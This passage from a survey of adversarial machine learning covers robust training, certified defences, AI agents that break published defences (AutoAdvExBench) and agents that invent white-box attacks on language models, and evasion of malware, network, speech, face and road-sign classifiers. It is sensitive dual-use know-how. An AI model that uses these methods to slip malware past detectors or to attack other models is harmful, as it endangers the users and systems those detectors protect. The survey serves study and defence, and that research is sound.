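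Protecting a feature may not always reduce accuracy. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) analysed linear classifiers in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* and found that a defender can protect some directions in the data without losing accuracy, but must trade accuracy for robustness in others.

Much of the recent improvement has come from more data and computation. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images. In one comparison, a network trained only on the original images was 56.9% accurate under PGD, while one trained on a mixture with 90% generated images reached 73.8%. Making the network larger and training it for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 75.0%.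 This nearly matches the best RobustBench result, and the network's accuracy on unaltered images, 95.8%, is higher.

Larger networks and datasets may not raise robust accuracy to 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with both but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people and so weren't valid adversarial examples.

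### Certified defences

AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack could lower. A certified defence gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within a given distance can change the label. RobustBench's rules cite the work of Cohen and colleagues (2019) on randomised smoothing as an example. Their classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image can't alter the votes very much. If each value gets normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the winning class receives at least a share p of the votes, the label can't change within an L2 distance of

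σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. If σ is 0.5 and p is 90%, the distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If p is 99%, it is 1.16.

The proof covers every attack within that distance, including ones nobody has invented yet. It shows that the label is stable, but the label may still be incorrect. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, and an L-infinity attack limited to 8/255 can reach an L2 distance of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, well beyond both of these examples. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the classifier estimates p from a limited number of noisy copies.

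### Testing defences automatically

Adaptive attacks take expert work, and researchers have used them to show that more than 30 peer-reviewed defences were ineffective. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences, taken from research code, and 24 simplified versions from a course on evaluating robustness. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its original value.

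General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that follows the steps of a human expert: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent could run 31 of the 51 real defences and make 22 of them differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11, so the final success rate was about 21%. The same model broke 13 of the 24 simplified defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18.

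Many of the failures were software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Other failures came from obfuscated gradients. In one case the model got around a non-differentiable step by making up a gradient for it, the sum of the pixels, which didn't help it find adversarial examples.

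These results are from March 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. *Claudini* (2026) described agents that developed new white-box attacks on language models by repeatedly proposing, coding and testing changes to existing ones. The new attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

### How much progress this is

One argument that defences are making progress is that the problem is well defined. Researchers agree on the datasets, the distances and the usual values of epsilon, and a program can check whether an attack has worked. PGD training withstood the adaptive attacks that defeated most other defences of its time, and later work built on it to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from under 50% to about 75%.

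Rando and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They say that progress was slow even on this simple problem, and that poor evaluations often held it back. Research has since moved to language models, where an attacker can write almost any text, with no obvious equivalent of epsilon to limit it. There is often no exact test of success either, since people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could pass without meaningful progress.

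The history of image defences gives some support to their warning. Reviewers accepted defences that were later broken by attacks using a better choice of gradient, even though there was an exact test of whether an attack had succeeded. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench still fails on about a quarter of the images when attacks can change each pixel value by at most eight brightness levels, although the task has only ten classes. Automated agents could make thorough testing much cheaper, but they also need a reliable way to tell whether an attack has succeeded.

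## Malware, network traffic, speech and physical objects

An attacker who has calculated new pixel values to fool an image classifier can save them directly as an image. A malware detector usually works from a less direct representation of its input, such as a list of ones and zeros that records which permissions a program requests and which functions it calls. An attacker with the detector's gradients can work out which entries to change, but then needs a program that matches the new list and still works as intended.

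*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes feature space from problem space. Feature space contains the numbers a model takes as input, while problem space contains the real objects, such as programs, PDF files and sound recordings.

### From numbers back to working objects

Suppose a network monitor describes each connection by its number of packets, total bytes and average packet size. One connection has 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 500. An attack in feature space might change these values to 11 packets, 4,500 bytes and an average of 550. But 4,500 bytes in 11 packets average about 409. The altered values may fool the monitor, but no real connection can have them.

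Finding an object to match a list of features is easier for images and sound than for programs. The network computes the features from the pixels or sound samples, and every step has a derivative, so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels or samples and change them directly. A program's features usually come from analysis software, which has no useful derivative, so the attacker has to modify the program, extract its features again and check the new values.

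Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on an attack in problem space. The attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding code but not removing it. The object must keep its function, so malware must still do its damage. The object must also look plausible to a person who inspects it. The changes must survive any processing before classification, such as a step that strips out unused code.

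Meeting these constraints can alter features the attacker didn't mean to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. Suppose a linear detector gives a program a score of 1.5, where anything above zero counts as malicious. Adding a function with a weight of −2 would by itself lower the score to −0.5. But if the function needs a library and a permission with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, the score only falls to 0.2, and the detector still classifies the program as malicious.

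They also prove that a real object can evade the classifier only if a successful attack exists in feature space under the constraints that apply there. A successful attack in feature space doesn't guarantee that such an object exists, unless the attacker can set every feature freely, as with pixels. Tests in feature space can therefore exaggerate the danger, or understate it if they impose a limit that real attackers don't face, such as a maximum number of changed features.

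### Malware

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, adapted JSMA to Android apps. They trained neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. DREBIN describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attack could only add features that appear in the app's manifest, a file that declares the app's components and permissions, where an extra line shouldn't affect how the app runs. It could not remove features, and it could add at most 20, while the average malicious app had 62.

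Each feature is either present or absent, so the attack can't change it by a small amount. In each round, it switches on the absent feature with the largest derivative for the "benign" class and then recomputes the derivatives. It doesn't need JSMA's full saliency map because there are only two classes.

Across 35 networks, the attack caused between 35% and 84% of the previously detected malware to be classified as benign. (The paper's text gives the lower end as 50%, but three networks in its table are below that.) Restricting the detector to manifest features was meant to make it harder to fool, but raised the rate to as much as 99%. This is unsurprising, since the detector then relied entirely on features that the attacker could add.

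Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could spot many of these additions without machine learning, for example by looking for permissions that an app requests but never uses. Their attack copies pieces of real benign apps into malware. The copied code never runs, so it shouldn't interfere with the malicious code, and they designed it to survive the automatic removal of unused code. They tested the attack on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the detectors.

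The attack targeted DREBIN's original detector, a linear SVM, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. It produced an evasive version of every detected app that the researchers' software could transform, usually in under 100 seconds. Pierazzi and colleagues also checked that the altered apps installed and started on a simulated phone, which is a weaker test than confirming that the malware still worked.

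Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features. But a single piece of copied code can add many at once, and the apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in size and complexity from those that evaded the ordinary detector. Counting changed features had therefore made the defence look stronger than it was. The hardening also reduced detection before any attack. Sec-SVM detected 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, compared with 5,330 for the ordinary SVM.

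An attacker can also search among real files without using gradients. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack in which Xu and colleagues evolved malicious PDFs with genetic programming, which makes random changes and builds on the more promising results. The attack added and removed parts of each file, and used a sandbox, an isolated test computer, to check that the malicious network activity remained. Biggio and colleagues' earlier PDF attack had only added keywords to a feature list. Xu and colleagues found that the detectors relied heavily on whether a file contained font objects, which have nothing to do with whether it is malicious. A defender could remove such a clue, so an attack that depends on it may not work for long.

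Many of these attacks add harmless material, as good-word attacks on spam filters did. A monotonic classifier blocks that approach because additional features can only make an input look more suspicious. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, one such classifier for Windows malware had many false alarms and detected 13% less malware on average. They also suggest that an attacker might evade it by starting with a benign app and adding a small amount of malicious code.

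### Network traffic

FGSM is poorly suited to network traffic features because it changes all of them at once and ignores how they depend on one another. JSMA changes fewer features but also ignores these dependencies. In the earlier example, raising only the average packet size would also describe a connection that can't exist. Padding each of the 10 packets with 100 bytes, by contrast, raises the total to 6,000 bytes and the average to 600, which is consistent. A realistic test has to change the traffic itself and then recompute the features.

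Much of the research hasn't done this. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) points out that even Merzouk and colleagues' earlier study of whether such attacks are practical considered only feature-space attacks. It also criticises reviews of the field for ignoring detectors that change over time. An attack calculated against one version of a model may fail after the model is updated.

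*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds the objection that an intruder doesn't have the gradients of a company's detector and isn't supposed to be able to query it. The paper argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the most practical attacks, and questions whether resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks are justified here. This argument is stronger against white-box attacks than against evasion in general. Sethi and Kantardzic's attacks on network data, for example, needed only probing.

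### Text

Words can't be changed in small steps either. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a gradient shows how to change those numbers. But a small step from the embedding of "great" almost certainly won't land on the embedding of another word, and moving to the nearest word may just return "great". A larger step may reach "terrible", which changes the meaning and perhaps the true class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, therefore describes attacks on text as substitutions of characters, words or whole sentences.

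Pierazzi and colleagues include one such attack, TextBugger, in their comparison. It finds the words that most affect the classifier's output, then alters their spelling or replaces them with words of similar meaning. It ranks the words using gradients if it has access to the model, and otherwise by measuring how the score changes when each word is removed. If a spam filter's score is 0.90 for a message, 0.60 without "free" and 0.88 without "today", "free" is the better word to change. In the TextBugger study, people judged whether the altered text was still plausible, since no distance between embeddings can guarantee that a sentence keeps its meaning.

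The bytes of a computer file are discrete too. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses an attack called GCG, which uses the gradient only to shortlist positions and new values. The attack then tries candidates from the shortlist and keeps the best. Trying more candidates at each step helped only up to a point, because the gradient had already picked out the most important changes.

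### Speech

A sound recording is a list of numbers that an attacker can adjust gradually, but a speech recogniser has to produce a whole sentence instead of a single label. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that divides each second of sound into 50 frames. For every frame, it gives a probability to each letter, a space and a blank. To produce the text, the system merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks, so the sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb".

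Many sequences produce the same phrase, so the loss function used to train DeepSpeech adds up the probabilities of all of them and takes the negative logarithm of the total. Carlini and Wagner minimised this loss for their target phrase, together with the squared size of the perturbation. They also capped its loudness and lowered the cap after each success, much as their L-infinity attack on images lowers its threshold.

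They took 100 recordings and chose ten false transcriptions at random for each. The attack produced the exact transcription they had chosen every time. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its highest peak was about 1/35 as high. They compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. But at the loud end of the 95% range, the perturbation was only 15 decibels quieter, with a peak nearly a fifth as high as the recording's.

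A modified loss reduced the average to −38 decibels. It stops raising a character's probability once that character is the most likely one in its frame, just as the logit margin stops having an effect once an image has the target label. But these quieter examples worked reliably only with a simple decoder that takes the most likely character in each frame. The standard attack could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, at −20 decibels. Making it transcribe nothing was easier and took less than −45 decibels.

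FGSM couldn't produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell quickly at first along the FGSM direction, then levelled off well before the transcription matched the phrase. Carlini and Wagner take this as evidence that the linear explanation of adversarial examples doesn't hold for audio. The contrast with images may be smaller than they suggest, since FGSM is also poor at reaching a chosen class on ImageNet. FGSM could still cause untargeted errors in speech, but errors such as transcribing "sentence" as "sentense" are of little use to an attacker.

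None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. Carlini and Wagner could make examples that survived added noise or MP3 compression, but had to make the perturbation about 10 or 15 decibels louder. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues write that people could easily hear the perturbations in earlier targeted attacks. They hid theirs using auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes a quieter one inaudible, and confirmed with listeners that the result was effectively imperceptible. The attack still produced the chosen sentence every time. They also made examples that survived simulated room acoustics, a step towards playing them aloud. The CommanderSong attack did work over the air, but *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) notes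 that its designers had tested it only on music clips.

### Printed images

An altered picture or road sign also reaches the classifier through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3. They did not adapt the attacks to printing. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen images, and the photographer held the phone roughly straight above the page in normal indoor light.

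They defined the destruction rate as the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after they are printed and photographed. The table gives the results for an epsilon of 16 brightness levels.

| Attack | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on photos of them | Accuracy on photos of clean images | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
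| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterative method, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

Printing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class method fooled the network on nearly every digital image, but rarely did so once the images were printed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks depend on finer patterns, which a printer and camera easily disturb. In separate tests, few adversarial images stopped fooling the network when brightness or contrast changed, but blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped up to 80% to 90% of those made by the iterative methods. When the researchers printed only images that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence in digital form, the destruction rate for the least-likely-class method, meaning the share of images that no longer fooled the network, rose to 87.5%.

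FGSM did worse in a later repetition, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), where printing destroyed both plain FGSM and plain PGD perturbations at epsilons of up to 16 levels. The attacks worked again when modified to account for the printer and camera, using the same approximation that Athalye and colleagues used against defences that clean up images. In many cases they reduced accuracy to zero. These results come from only 113 photographs.

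Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a crime*, printed patterns on eyeglass frames to fool face recognition systems. The wearer could avoid recognition or pass as somebody else. The attack can change only the pixels the frames cover, but it can change them a lot. It also needs colours that a printer can reproduce, with smooth transitions between them so that the glasses look ordinary. The main experiments were white-box, and the wearer's pose, distance and lighting varied little.

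### Road signs and changing viewpoints

A car's camera captures a road sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches. An attacker can account for this variation with expectation over transformation, here averaging over many views instead of a defence's random choices. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method and used it to make 3D-printed objects that fooled classifiers from a wide range of viewpoints.

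Suppose the correct class leads the target by 3 logits from each of three viewpoints. One pattern shifts the gap by 9 in the target's favour from the first viewpoint and has no effect from the others. Another shifts it by 3.5 from all three. The first has a much larger effect from one viewpoint, but only the second makes the classifier output the target from all three. If there are only two classes, the average cross-entropy for the target is about 2.0 for the first pattern and 0.5 for the second, so an attack that minimises the average would select the second.

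Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied this idea to stop signs. In simplified form, they minimised

λ × size of δ + printing penalty + average over i of J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(δ), t).

Here the xᵢ are images of the sign under different conditions, some photographed and some generated by cropping or brightening. Tᵢ moves and scales the perturbation δ to match each image, and J is the loss for the target class, t. The printing penalty discourages colours that a printer can't reproduce. The attack also changes only the sign, since an attacker can't control what stands behind it.

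A network trained on US road signs classified a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign when it carried black and white stickers that looked like street art. This happened from all 15 tested positions, 5 to 40 feet away. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering caused the same error from 10 of the 15. The researchers also filmed the sign with the street-art stickers from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the network classified it as the speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames. On a second network, the success rate was 80% in the stationary test and 87.5% from the car.

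Eykholt and colleagues built these classifiers themselves and cropped every image by hand so that the sign appeared in the expected position. With partly random cropping, one network classified the stop sign as the chosen speed limit in 70% of images and the other in 60%. Counting any wrong label, the networks misclassified the sign in 90% and 100% of images, respectively. The tests also didn't include locating the sign in a wider scene, which a real car has to do.

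Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested attacks on YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a whole scene. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Of the successful examples made with the iterated sign method, 32% stopped working at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. They concluded that existing attacks wouldn't disrupt detection from a moving car, because each perturbation works only over a narrow range of distances.

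The detector performed poorly in these tests even without an attack. At 1.5 metres, it found the sign in only 28% of the photographs of unaltered prints and 27% of those altered with the iterated method. The perturbation had stopped working, but a car that missed 72% of ordinary stop signs would be unsafe. Greater distance didn't always weaken the attack either. When FGSM examples made for a separate sign classifier were photographed from further away, the destruction rate fell from 70% to 22%, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the coarser patterns in FGSM examples.

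Lu and colleagues used attacks designed for a single digital image, whereas Eykholt and colleagues optimised theirs over many views. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Changing the distance defeats a perturbation optimised without regard to distance, but isn't a dependable defence against one optimised to work at different distances. Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of their attack also worked on object detectors. Self-driving systems can combine several video frames to track an object, and *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that this makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them.

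### What real attackers do

Evidence of criminals using these methods is scarce. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also obtained data from a security company with a deep-learning detector for phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

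Evading a classifier often isn't enough for an attack to succeed. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop high-volume activity, including repeated queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system doesn't respond at once, so a spammer can't easily tell which message caused a block. A phishing page also has to deceive a person, which Apruzzese, Conti and Wang note that earlier research had mostly neglected. They ran two user studies with 470 people on how users perceive phishing pages altered to evade detection.

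Skilled attackers may not need gradients even when evasion is their only goal. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were also the last to submit, which suggests that an attack with few queries can still take a lot of human work. Among 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

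Practitioners seem to share this scepticism. Apruzzese and colleagues recall that a 2022 research seminar opened with a survey of people who work with machine learning, and several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation, and argues that many of them are weak evidence of actual risk. In some, academics attacked a real product without malice. In others, a successful attack wouldn't have given a criminal anything useful.

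More recent evidence supports this. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and that employees then reported. Most belonged to small campaigns, about which automated systems had little data. Other phishers have disguised Facebook's logo simply by writing the name in capitals and a different font. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited the finding that there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

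None of this proves that such attacks don't happen, and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* can't yet prove its claim, according to its slides. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. The phishing sample consisted of pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any page the detector confidently accepted, which is the result a strong attack aims for. Boulila and colleagues avoided that problem by starting with messages that had got through, but they could study only those that a recipient had recognised as phishing.

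Defenders also have reasons to test with gradients even if attackers don't use them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* argues that an attacker could replace the gradient with random choices and keep whichever change works best. A gradient attack lets the defender find the same weaknesses sooner. Eykholt and colleagues say that an attacker might reconstruct a car's model by reverse engineering, so keeping its weights secret may not be enough.

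This reasoning holds only if the test covers the kinds of change that attackers make. A detector could withstand every perturbation within a small epsilon and still accept a phishing page unlike any in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend basing threat models on the whole system and on what an attack costs. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.
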